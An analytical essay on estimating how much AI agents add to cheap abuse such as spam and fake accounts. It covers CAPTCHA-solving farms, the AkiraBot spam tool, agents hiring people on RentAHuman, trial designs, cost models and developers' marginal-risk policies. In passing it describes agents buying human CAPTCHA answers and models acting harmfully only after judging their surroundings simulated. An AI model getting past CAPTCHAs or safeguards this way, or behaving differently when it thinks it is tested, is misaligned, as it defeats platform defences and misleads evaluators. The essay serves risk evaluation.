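Spammers have already combined a language model with paid CAPTCHA solving. SentinelLABS's *AkiraBot* describes a program that has advertised dubious marketing services through website contact forms and chat windows since September 2024. An OpenAI model wrote a different message for each website, which probably helped the messages get past spam filters. The program first imitated an ordinary visitor's browser and, if that failed, used outside CAPTCHA-solving services.

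The program's logs listed more than 80,000 websites as successfully spammed, and SentinelLABS counted more than 420,000 targets in all. OpenAI disabled the account key the spammer used.

The model and the solving services did different jobs, and each made the other more useful, because a message achieves little unless it gets past both the form and any filter. But AkiraBot isn't an AI agent, because the model only wrote the text and ordinary scripts did the rest. SentinelLABS doesn't say whether the solving services employed people, how many messages needed a paid answer or what those answers cost. The case therefore shows that spammers use the combination, but not how much the paid solving added.

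### Marketplaces where agents hire people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for online and physical jobs that go beyond solving CAPTCHAs. Software can post a job, choose a worker and arrange payment without anyone opening a browser.

For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 job advertisements visible on the site two weeks after its launch. Of these, 99 were posted through software connections rather than the ordinary website. The advertisements offered 12,049 places for workers in total, at a median of $25 per worker. The researchers judged some to be abusive, including eight for account fraud. One advertiser offered $12 to $15 for each new US email and internet phone account, roughly 50 times the average price of a US phone verification. The two products differ, but the price makes the site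 an unlikely first choice for an attacker who wants accounts in bulk.

Mehta and Deshkumar compare the RentAHuman marketplace to solving farms, except that its workers can act in the physical world. The comparison fairly describes what the site makes possible, but the evidence for it is weaker. Researchers have bought answers from solving farms and timed them, while the evidence from RentAHuman consists almost entirely of advertisements.

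Few of those advertisements show a hired worker. The fill rate is 2.4% in the paper's text (295 of the places offered) but 0.8% in a table. Of 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 had no filled place, though some people may have done the work while applying. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but the advertiser never accepted the application or paid.

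It is also unclear how many of the advertisers were agents. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, which suggests automation, but a person with a simple script could do the same. The site's own labels don't help, because in February the site labeled the advertiser as human in 300 of the 303 cases, including every job that came through a software connection.

The evidence was little clearer by the end of May. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman, and found that advertisers had already cancelled 531. Of the 779 that offered a real task, 72 had a label linking them to an agent or bot, and those 72 used only 20 different names. Two rival marketplaces were nearly empty and remained so in August. YeckehZaare stresses that listings don't show whether anyone did the work or received payment.

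An evaluator can use these listings as evidence of what advertisers ask for and offer to pay. To estimate what an agent could actually obtain, the evaluator would need records of jobs that were accepted, delivered and paid for.

### A test with three conditions

A controlled test can measure what paid help adds without relying on those advertisements. The evaluator sets the same task, such as opening accounts on a test website, under three conditions:

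- **Agent alone.** The agent has its usual tools but can't buy anything.
- **Agent with a budget.** The agent can also spend up to a fixed sum on simulated human services.
- **Human operator with the same budget.** A person does the task with the same services and whatever software the baseline includes, but without the agent.

The simulated services should behave like real ones. A simulated farm might charge $2 per thousand answers, take 20 to 40 seconds, get some answers wrong and slow down when busy. A simulated odd-job worker would cost much more, take minutes to reply and sometimes refuse or ask who the client is. Using simulations keeps the evaluator from paying abusive businesses or misleading a real worker, as happened in 2023.

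In this invented example, each condition makes 1,000 attempts, each with one CAPTCHA. The agent costs 5 cents per attempt, solves 20% of CAPTCHAs itself and completes the rest of the registration 90% of the time. The farm solves 90% of the CAPTCHAs it receives. The human operator earns $6 an hour, spends two minutes on each attempt, sends the CAPTCHAs to the farm and completes the rest of the registration 98% of the time.

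| Condition | Accounts opened | Total cost | Cost per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 180 | $50 | 27.8 cents |
| Agent with a budget | 810 | $52 | 6.4 cents |
| Human operator with the same budget | 882 | $202 | 22.9 cents |

The difference between the agent's results with and without a budget measures how much paid help adds. Here, $2 worth of CAPTCHA answers gets the agent 630 more accounts.

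The difference between the agent with a budget and the human operator measures the agent's marginal uplift for an attacker who can already buy the same services. The agent opens slightly fewer accounts but saves 16.5 cents on each, almost all of it by filling in the forms. If the agent could solve 90% of CAPTCHAs itself, the attacker would save another quarter of a cent per account.

Comparing the agent alone with the human operator is misleading because the two conditions differ in both who does the work and whether they can buy help. In the example, the agent alone costs more per account than the person, so an evaluator who ran only those two conditions would find no saving. An attacker might also do best with a person and an agent working together, which would take a fourth condition to measure.

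The evaluator should count what the agent spends on arranging help. *Diagon* (2026), a simulated market in which AI agents hire other agents, charges the hiring agent for its own reasoning about bids, selection, checking and payment as well as for the work. This overhead can matter a great deal for cheap services. An agent that uses 5 cents' worth of tokens to arrange each 0.2-cent CAPTCHA answer makes the answer 26 times as expensive. The evaluator should also record any hint from a researcher, since a single hint changed the course of the GPT-4 run.

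A weakness of simulation is that an agent may behave differently if it recognises that the services aren't real. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. An agent might likewise spend more freely or lie more readily if it takes a worker for a program. The original incident also shows why the evaluator has to check that the test network is cut off from the internet.

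### Money, identity and accounts

Once an agent can buy CAPTCHA answers, something else will limit it, such as the cost of phone verification. Suppose the test website also requires a phone verification at 26 cents, and the agent and the human operator each have $100 to spend on services. If they buy verifications only for registrations that have passed every other step, each can open about 381 accounts before the money runs out, so using the agent saves only labour.

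Proof of identity can be harder for an agent to buy than a phone verification. Of the 779 tasks that YeckehZaare examined, 31% called for proof of the worker's identity and 24% required the worker to use or verify an account. Services may have similar requirements for their customers. An agent has no passport or bank account, so it has to use someone else's, steal one or find a service that doesn't require one. GPT-4 needed help with a CAPTCHA to sign up for a CAPTCHA-solving service.

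The evaluator therefore has to choose what the agent starts with according to the danger under study. A criminal who uses an agent can give it a bank card and an existing account with a farm in a few minutes, so a test of misuse should supply both. An agent that acts without anyone's approval would have to obtain them itself. A test of that danger should supply neither and record how far the agent gets before it needs to pay for something.

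## Estimating harm from a difference in cost

A saving increases risk only if it makes attacks more frequent, more successful or more damaging. An evaluator therefore has to estimate how many more victims a lower price would lead to.

### When an attack pays

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) models attackers who want money. If an attack costs *C*, succeeds with probability *p* and then brings in *V*, its expected profit is

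pV − C

The attacker goes ahead only if the expected payoff exceeds the cost. An attack that costs $10 and succeeds one time in ten is worthwhile only against targets that would yield more than $100.

A fall in cost therefore matters most where many targets lie just below that line. For example, suppose two markets each have 10,000 potential victims. In both, an attack succeeds 10% of the time, and an agent cuts its cost from $10 to $5.

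| Gain from a success | Expected gain per attack | Targets in market A | Targets in market B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $80 | $8 | 0 | 1,000 |
| $20 | $2 | 9,000 | 8,000 |

At $10 per attack, only the 1,000 richest targets in each market are profitable to attack. Halving the cost saves the attackers in market A $5,000 but doesn't change the number of attacks. In market B, the number of attacks doubles because the next 1,000 targets each yield an expected $8, which now exceeds the $5 cost of an attack.

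Harm in market B grows more slowly than the number of attacks because the new victims have less to take. If victims lose exactly what attackers gain, expected losses rise by 16%, from $50,000 to $58,000. But victims often lose more than attackers gain, as noted in the same paper. If each success also costs the victim $200 in repairs, expected losses rise by 40%, from $70,000 to $98,000.

*C* is the cost of the whole attack, so making one step cheaper lowers the break-even point only in proportion to that step's share of the cost. For the US account that costs 26.2 cents, free CAPTCHA solving would lower the break-even point to 26 cents, so the only additional accounts worth opening would be those expected to earn between 26 and 26.2 cents.

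Defenders can also make attacks unprofitable by blocking enough of them, and *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) uses the same condition to calculate how many. If every attack that gets past them succeeds, attacking stops being profitable once they block a share of 1 − *C*/*V*, where *C* is the cost of an attack and *V* is the gain from a successful one. With a gain of $100 and a cost of $40, that share is 60%. If an agent halves the cost to $20, it rises to 80%. In general, when the cost halves, defenders have to halve the share of attacks that get through.

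Some attacks have a large up-front cost, such as the cost of finding a flaw in a program, which the attacker spreads over many victims. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why criminals mostly ignore obscure software. A program with 10,000 users is easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier. If each victim is worth $1, a flaw in the smaller program brings in $10,000. That is a loss if finding the flaw costs $20,000, but a profit if an agent finds it for $5,000.

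Carlini and colleagues also measured the break-even point for one task, searching half a million emails from the bankrupt company Enron for passwords and other secrets. Ordinary software cost $1.50 and found about 300 passwords, while language models cost roughly $60 to $100 and found twice as many. By their calculation, the models were worth paying for only if a password was worth more than 40 cents.

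The argument that errors hardly matter to such an attacker, because a 10% failure rate only reduces the value of the attack by 10%, holds when margins are wide. But an attack that brings in $100 and costs $95 loses money if a tenth of the income disappears, and the attacks that a small saving makes possible are the ones with thin margins.

The hard part in practice is counting the targets whose yield is close to the cost of attacking them. No published data rank potential victims by yield, so an evaluator usually has to try several plausible distributions and report how much the estimate changes. The break-even condition also doesn't apply well to spies or people with a political cause, who may attack at a loss. For them, it is more useful to estimate how much more they could do on a fixed budget with an AI agent than without one.

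### From attackers to yearly losses

Two papers from December 2025 estimate harm as a yearly sum in dollars. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The calculation multiplies four factors:

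expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The work has six steps.

1. The researchers choose a scenario by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method, such as a criminal group that uses ransomware against small firms.
2. They divide the attack into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. The attack succeeds only if every stage does, so they multiply the stages' probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the previous stage worked.
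3. They estimate all four factors for a baseline in which AI gives attackers negligible help, using past cases and data from governments, police and security companies.
4. They choose tests that indicate how capable an AI model is. For cyberattacks these were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws.
5. Experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve test tasks up to a given difficulty. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. After a discussion, they estimate again.
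6. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies them. Repeating this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible losses.

In an invented example, 100 attackers each try an attack 20 times a year. The attack has three stages with success rates of 50%, 40% and 50%, so one attempt in ten succeeds. Each success does $50,000 of damage, so the expected loss is $10 million a year. Suppose AI adds 20 attackers, lets all 120 try 25 times a year, and raises the first stage's success rate to 60%. The expected loss rises by 80% to $18 million a year, even though no single factor rises by more than 25%.

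The baseline comes from actual crimes, so it already reflects any labour and services the criminals bought, but it does not separate them out or give their prices. To use a measured saving in this method, an evaluator has to convert it into additional attackers or attempts. The profit condition offers a starting point for that conversion. The methods paper deliberately puts less weight on cost than Rodriguez and colleagues, who treated a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's resources. Solving the CAPTCHA, at 0.76% of the cost of a US account, would fall far below that threshold.

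### What the nine cyber models found

For seven of the nine kinds of attack, expected losses were higher with the best AI of October 2025 than in the baseline. Amateur phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into giving up money or passwords, had the largest proportional increase. The number of successful ransomware attacks grew a lot for small firms but only modestly for large ones. This is what one would expect if lower costs mainly make poorer targets worth attacking, though the researchers did not test that explanation.

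The increases came mostly from AI bringing in more attackers in some scenarios, and from AI raising the success rate or the damage in others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. Each had to supply about 50 estimates per round, so the researchers used AI estimators for the other eight scenarios. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary experts and had it answer as each one. A human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

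On the shared scenario, the AI estimators' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the AI estimators'. Multiplying estimates can easily produce a gap this large, because two factors that are each 70% lower reduce the total to about one-eleventh.

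Neither the human experts nor the AI estimators were clearly more reliable. One human expert's estimate for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The AI estimators agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because five personas of one model aren't very different. The AI estimators also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable model.

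Expected losses rose in all but two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large firms, where they fell. The AI estimators reasoned that current tools could hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also trace the fall to how the estimators expressed uncertainty. For quantities, the simulation uses a weighted average, (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6. If a baseline runs from 1 to 27 with a best guess of 2, the average is 6. If the estimate with AI runs from 2 to 4 with a best guess of 3, the average is 3. The average halves even though the best guess rises by half, only because the second range is narrower.

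Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative, not a forecast. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider the results more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. Their models assume that attackers can bypass all of an AI model's safeguards and that defenders don't react, and both assumptions raise the estimates. The nine scenarios also can't be added up into a worldwide total. The method can't estimate harm from an entirely new kind of attack, because it works by multiplying a baseline that would be zero.

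The phishing result needs particular caution. Phishing depends on persuading people, and neither of the two tests measures persuasion.

### What a controlled trial adds

A trial can replace some of these guesses with measurements. Researchers decide at random who gets the AI model, so if the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, the model must be the cause. A trial can measure how much more often people succeed with the model, or how much less they spend, but not how many people would take up crime or how often they would try.

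Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. They measure uplift as a ratio:

U = result of people with AI / result of people alone

The ratios they collected from published studies of biological weapons tasks range from 0.94, where people with AI did slightly worse than people without it, to 2.5. If nobody can do the task without AI, the ratio is infinite, and they treat that as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny.

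In their design, the people working alone have ordinary tools such as a search engine. A novice who cannot break into an email account with these tools scores zero, so a single success with an agent makes the ratio infinite, even if the novice could have paid a service about $300 for the same result. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people with experience of running such studies, lists among the threats to a trial's validity a control group that doesn't represent the relevant alternative.

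Under *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers should justify what the control group gets. One option is "standard practice", which for a spammer includes hiring people.

### A control group that can hire people

An evaluator could test this for fake accounts by giving two groups of participants the same resources: $20 each, a day, and a test website that the evaluator owns. Both groups could buy from the same simulated farms and account sellers, but only one would also have the agent. Participants should keep what they don't spend, because otherwise they have no reason to look for the cheaper method.

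Some sellers should take the money and deliver nothing, and prices should rise when a participant places a large order. If the evaluator hands over a list of reliable suppliers, the control group will do better than a newcomer could, and the agent will seem less useful than it is.

In this invented result, participants open the following numbers of accounts:

| Condition | Working accounts per person |
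|---|---|
| No agent, nothing to buy | 15 |
| No agent, simulated services | 60 |
| Agent and simulated services | 72 |

The third group opened 4.8 times as many working accounts as people who couldn't buy anything, and 1.2 times as many as people who could. The guidelines' template for stating such a result requires the population, the comparison and the period. Here the claim would be that, among adults with basic scripting skills, access to the agent raised the number of working accounts opened in a day from 60 to 72, compared with a group that had the same money and services. It would also need a confidence interval and a warning against applying the result to other people or tasks.

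Control participants may secretly use an AI model, which would hide part of the agent's effect. The guidelines recommend logging what participants use and reporting results by assigned group, whether or not participants followed the rules. If a language model simulates the hired workers, it should solve CAPTCHAs about as well as people do.

The two papers set different standards of evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues worry most about missing a real danger. They accept the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, but want a trial large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. To guard against false findings in a young field, the guidelines limit the risk of a false alarm to 0.5% for new claims. A trial that met both standards would need about 50% more participants than one that met only Vaccaro and colleagues' standard. If a trial finds no clear difference, Vaccaro and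 colleagues want a further test of whether the effect is small enough to ignore, since a small trial can easily miss a large effect.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes, after trying out a protocol on volunteers, that uplift studies should describe how AI changes what people do rather than look for a statistically significant effect. Description would help here too. It could show, for example, that participants with the agent still sent every CAPTCHA to a farm of human solvers. But comparing costs requires a number, so an evaluator of cheap abuse would want both.

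### Cost, ethics and unrepresentative participants

Trials can be slow and expensive. METR (2026) describes one in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus, using either a language model or only the internet. It cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year. Developers released four leading models during the trial. Access to a language model had no significant effect on whether novices completed the three main tasks, which surprised most of the experts who had made predictions.

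A one-day trial with a test website should cost far less, but its result could go out of date just as quickly. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using old trials to work out how uplift depends on test scores, then estimating a new model's uplift from its scores alone. For an agent that competes with hired people, the estimate would also need current prices.

For ethical reasons, researchers have to use a safe substitute for the real task and show that success at the substitute predicts success at the real task. The guidelines also suggest offering the control group access to the AI afterwards, for fairness. That would be unwise if the trial used a model with its safeguards removed, which *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) says may be necessary to measure the most that a model can do.

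The participants seldom resemble attackers. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, recruited mainly through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. Such people may use the AI badly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong. *STREAM (ChemBio)* reports that participants can rely on AI too much or too little, and most of the people interviewed for it thought safety trials should train participants or recruit people who already know the tools.

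An experienced spammer knows how to get the most out of an agent and which farms are reliable. A volunteer knows neither, so the trial could overestimate or underestimate the agent's uplift. Training volunteers only on the agent would create a new bias. The evaluator should train both groups to use the simulated services, and train the agent's users on the agent as well.

### Checking the estimate against the market

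If agents are replacing hired workers, the markets for those workers should change. An evaluator can write down the expected changes in advance and then look for them.

| Measure | Expected if agents replace workers | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Price of human work | Falls | New competitors, easier tests, ordinary software |
| Workers' pay | Falls, with fewer tasks on offer | More people looking for work, exchange rates |
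| Sellers' stock of accounts | Rises, if agents make accounts cheaper to produce | Weak demand, or accounts that platforms have already blocked |
| Volume of abuse | Rises, if the saving pays for more attacks | Elections, ticket sales, better detection |

A fall in a single price is weak evidence of uplift from AI agents. CAPTCHA workers' pay, for example, collapsed years before AI agents were available. AI could also lower their pay without solving any CAPTCHAs, if people who lost legitimate jobs to it turned to this work.

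Agents can even raise prices. An agent that pays a farm to solve its CAPTCHAs increases demand for the farm's workers. Agents that open more accounts also need more phone numbers. If phone verification prices rose while CAPTCHA prices fell, that would be consistent with agents replacing CAPTCHA services and increasing demand for phone verification. The Cambridge index would show the rise in phone verification prices, but there is no comparable public record of what CAPTCHA workers earn.

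Comparing two products from the same seller removes some of the other explanations. AI models, for example, handle distorted letters much better than icons that the visitor has to click in order. If a farm's price for letters fell by 40% over a year and its price for icons by 10%, wages, exchange rates and general competition could explain little of the difference because they affect both prices, though ordinary letter-reading software could still explain it.

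### What criminals report using

The broadest evidence on adoption so far comes from criminals' conversations. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched underground forums for discussions of AI. Their main sample has 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. They read about 3,200 of these threads closely and later added data up to July 2026.

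They found early adoption where crime was already highly automated, as in social media bots, search ranking manipulation, and some romance scams, but little sign that AI had changed the technical side of cybercrime or made it much easier for beginners to start. Coding assistants mostly helped people who could already program, while beginners got more use from ready-made scripts. Those scripts are another cheap substitute that limits what an agent can add.

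This partly supports the nine cyber models, which also had their largest increase in phishing, a crime that depends on messages. It fits less well with the increases they estimated for more technical attacks. But the two don't directly conflict, because the models estimate what would happen if attackers made full use of AI, while the forums are evidence of what one group of criminals had done so far.

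Companies' threat reports are more alarming. One describes a Chinese intelligence office that replaced teams of analysts with Claude. Hughes and colleagues warn that security vendors have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. Their own source, forum discussions, may understate the threat because it leaves out governments and serious organised crime, and people with a profitable new method may not discuss it there. Neither kind of source shows how many attacks would have happened anyway.

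Soon after an agent's release, steady prices and volumes are also weak evidence that it adds little harm. Hughes and colleagues argue that criminals take a long time to build a working business around a new technology, and that many attempts fail first. If an evaluator predicts that an agent will double the number of fake accounts, steady prices a month later hardly count against the prediction. If prices and volumes are still steady after two years, the evaluator should lower the estimate, unless platforms have strengthened their defences in the meantime.

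## Deciding what a small marginal risk permits

An evaluator may find that an agent adds little harm because people already do the same work cheaply. The developer still has to decide whether that result justifies releasing the agent. That depends partly on the baseline and partly on how bad the existing harm is, which a marginal figure does not measure.

### Why developers decide by marginal risk

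Safeguards on an agent can only prevent harm that the agent would add. Suppose a developer can build new protections against only one of two crimes. Romance scams cost victims $50 million a year, and the agent would add $100,000. Invoice fraud costs $2 million, and the agent would add $600,000. The developer can prevent six times as much harm by protecting against invoice fraud, even though romance scams do far more damage in total.

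Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. If AI raises an attack's chance of success from 10% to 12% and changes nothing else, we can calculate that losses rise by 20% without knowing how many attackers there are or how much damage each does. GovAI makes a similar point about catastrophes, which are so rare that their absolute probability is very uncertain. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) applies the idea to organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI. These organisations often lack reliable data on how well the old process works, sometimes because people have assumed for years that it is safe, so the practical test is whether the new system is worse.

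*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. To convert a 20% rise into dollars or deaths, the evaluator needs to know the size of the existing harm, which is hard to measure. Measuring marginal risk avoids the need for that estimate only when the agent changes almost nothing.

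In the same paper, marginal risk is preferred for existing harms that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for new harms, such as an AI system escaping human control. Fake accounts and CAPTCHA solving clearly belong in the first group.

### How small increases add up

With a post-AI baseline, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 ICML paper, warns that every model can then look safe while the risk from all of them together becomes unacceptable. It finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. It recommends that developers state whether their baseline includes modern AI, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

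Suppose an attack costs $100, and developers have agreed to add safeguards to any new model that cuts the cost by 20% or more. Five models then come out one after another, and each cuts the current cost by 15%.

| Model | Cost of an attack | Cut since the previous model | Cut since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $85.00 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | $72.25 | 15% | 28% |
| 3 | $61.41 | 15% | 39% |
| 4 | $52.20 | 15% | 48% |
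| 5 | $44.37 | 15% | 56% |

No single model reaches the 20% trigger, but together the models cut the cost of an attack by 56%. If one attack in ten succeeds, an attacker could once profit only from victims who would yield more than $1,000 each, but can now profit from anyone who would yield more than $444. The second model would already have required safeguards if each model had been compared with a fixed baseline.

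Frequent releases make the problem worse. Erol and colleagues tracked one set of mathematics problems and found that the cost of solving them halved every seven months. If attack costs fell at that rate and a new model came out every two months, an attack using each model would cost about 18% less than one using the last, and each model would pass. After a year, the cost would have fallen by 69%. The result would be the same if six companies took turns, each releasing one model a year.

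*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily let total risk grow exponentially. For models with downloadable weights, it calls comparing each release with the developer's last one "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". It sees some value in comparing a new model with others on the market, so its objection is to treating that comparison as decisive.

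The best reply is that fixed baselines also have problems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, acknowledges in its 2025 report *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* that moving baselines can produce "risk creep". But it argues that a developer held to a baseline from, say, 2023 could fall behind less careful rivals, and might be unable to keep to that baseline without industry-wide standards. It also notes that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

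The market for human CAPTCHA solving illustrates that last point. Workers' pay fell by more than 90% between 2007 and 2010, so an evaluator in 2010 who compared the cost of a solving program with 2007 wages would have credited the software with savings that came from cheaper labour.

When attackers can hire people, small improvements from one AI model to the next can also matter less, even as they add up. Suppose agents solve CAPTCHAs for $4 per thousand, people charge $2, and five successive new agents each cut the agents' price by 15%, bringing it to $1.77. An attacker who already hires people gains nothing from the first four agents and saves 11% with the fifth, while one who can't hire anyone saves 56%. An evaluator who tracks only the price of agents would greatly exaggerate how much they help the first attacker.

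Marginal risk can also change after release without any new model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a downloadable model adds little risk if it only provides what people can already get cheaply and easily, but argues that a comparison on release day can't show how much harm the model will eventually cause. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can still get past the model's safeguards with prompts, and users can weaken those safeguards with further training.

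### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Some developers go further and let a rival's behaviour affect their own safeguards. In October 2025, GovAI found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

| Company | Date of wording | How other companies' models count |
|---|---|---|
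| Anthropic | July 2026 | They can help justify going ahead when the industry's total risk is high, with extra disclosure and approval |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may lower security if similar public models have weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if the threat would not occur without that particular model |
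| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers uplift beyond existing tools, including downloadable models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers uplift beyond existing tools, which may include rivals' models |

Google DeepMind's newer framework, from April 2026, still takes other companies' models into account.

To use its clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, find that lowering its own safeguards would "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Despite these conditions, the clause drew criticism when it came out, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI may drop the clause in its current rewrite of the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company considers the original 2023 framework obsolete for models that can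 hack autonomously. In OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, the rule for accepting leftover risk doesn't mention rivals.

OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards because, it says, a rival's unprotected model raises the risk for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Anthropic also allowed itself to lower its safeguards in its 2025 policy, arguing that its own contribution to the risk would be small in that situation. GovAI suggests that companies may also worry about the cost of safeguards and about falling behind competitors, although none of the frameworks gives either as a reason.

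Anthropic dropped that clause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, but the new version depends more broadly on what other companies do. The company had promised to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever others did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the industry, and says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

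The policy also sets rules for arguments based on marginal risk. If Anthropic finds that the industry's total risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish what it knows about competitors, how that affected the decision, the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally decide, but if the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve.

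In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back potentially unsafe models if someone else has released one first. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the change by replying that Anthropic always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That is a fair answer to anyone who thought the old promise was unconditional, but it doesn't show that the new policy is as safe as the old one.

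GovAI doubts that companies can apply competitor clauses reliably. A company has to know how capable the rival's model is, how good its safeguards are, and whether weakening the company's own safeguards would add to the total risk. Companies struggle to judge the first two even for their own models. Rivals may also keep their safeguards secret or exaggerate their models' abilities.

The answer to the third question depends largely on whether attackers can easily switch models. Suppose five developers each receive an equal share of abusive requests and block 90% of it. One developer's block rate falls to 50%, and the other four then lower theirs to 55%.

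| Do attackers switch? | Requests that succeed after the first developer weakens | Requests that succeed after the other four follow |
|---|---|---|
| All move to the weakest model | 50% | 50% |
| None move | 18% | 46% |

The four companies are right that lowering their safeguards changes nothing if every attacker switches. If none do, lowering them more than doubles successful abuse, even though each company is still more protective than the first developer, as OpenAI's clause requires. In practice, only some attackers switch. GovAI notes that some may not know which model is weakest, and that switching to a downloadable model can be difficult.

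Attackers can also combine models with different strengths, in which case a second poorly protected model adds risk even if everyone already uses the first. Models can cause harm by accident too, without an attacker. If a model sometimes gives dangerous health advice, exposing more users to it causes more harm, even if many other models do the same.

An evaluator can ask the same questions about hired people. Attackers know about CAPTCHA-solving farms and can start using one in minutes, so an agent that only solves CAPTCHAs adds little. But if an agent can pay a farm for answers, the farm is part of what makes the agent dangerous, so a developer shouldn't discount the agent's risk because the farm already exists.

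GovAI sees a problem with competitor clauses: if one developer lowers its safeguards, others may follow, and the least responsible company ends up setting the standard. Comparisons with hired people avoid this problem because a solving farm has no safeguards to lower in response.

### One developer's share of the risk

Some critics reject marginal risk as a defence for building dangerous AI. Only three to ten companies develop the most advanced models, depending on how one counts, so an equal share of the total risk is between a tenth and a third. If the total chance of a catastrophe were 10%, each company would be responsible for 1 to 3.3 percentage points, and few people would let a company take even a 1% chance of killing everyone.

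This argument holds when the risks are small and independent, but one company's marginal risk isn't always its equal share. If each of *n* developers independently has a chance *q* of causing the same catastrophe, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − q)^n

marginal risk of one developer = q(1 − q)^(n − 1)

The table gives the results for five developers.

| Chance for each developer | Total risk | Total risk if one stops | Marginal risk of one developer |
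|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 3.9% | 0.96 points |
| 4% | 18.5% | 15.1% | 3.4 points |
| 50% | 96.9% | 93.8% | 3.1 points |

If five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, one developer's marginal risk is almost exactly a fifth of the total, as the critics expect. If each has a 50% chance, it is only about a thirtieth, because another developer would probably cause the catastrophe anyway. The marginal risk also shrinks if the main danger is a flaw in the technology they all use, because one company's withdrawal would then hardly help.

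The low figure in the last row is not reassuring, though, because a developer's marginal risk is slightly lower when catastrophe is almost certain than when its chance is below one in five. The final column alone does not distinguish these two cases.

The critics also argue that the practice undermines cooperation. In the last row, one company stopping alone lowers the risk by 3 points, while all five stopping together would remove all 97 points. A company that treats its rivals' behaviour as fixed counts only the 3 points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a similar trap, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

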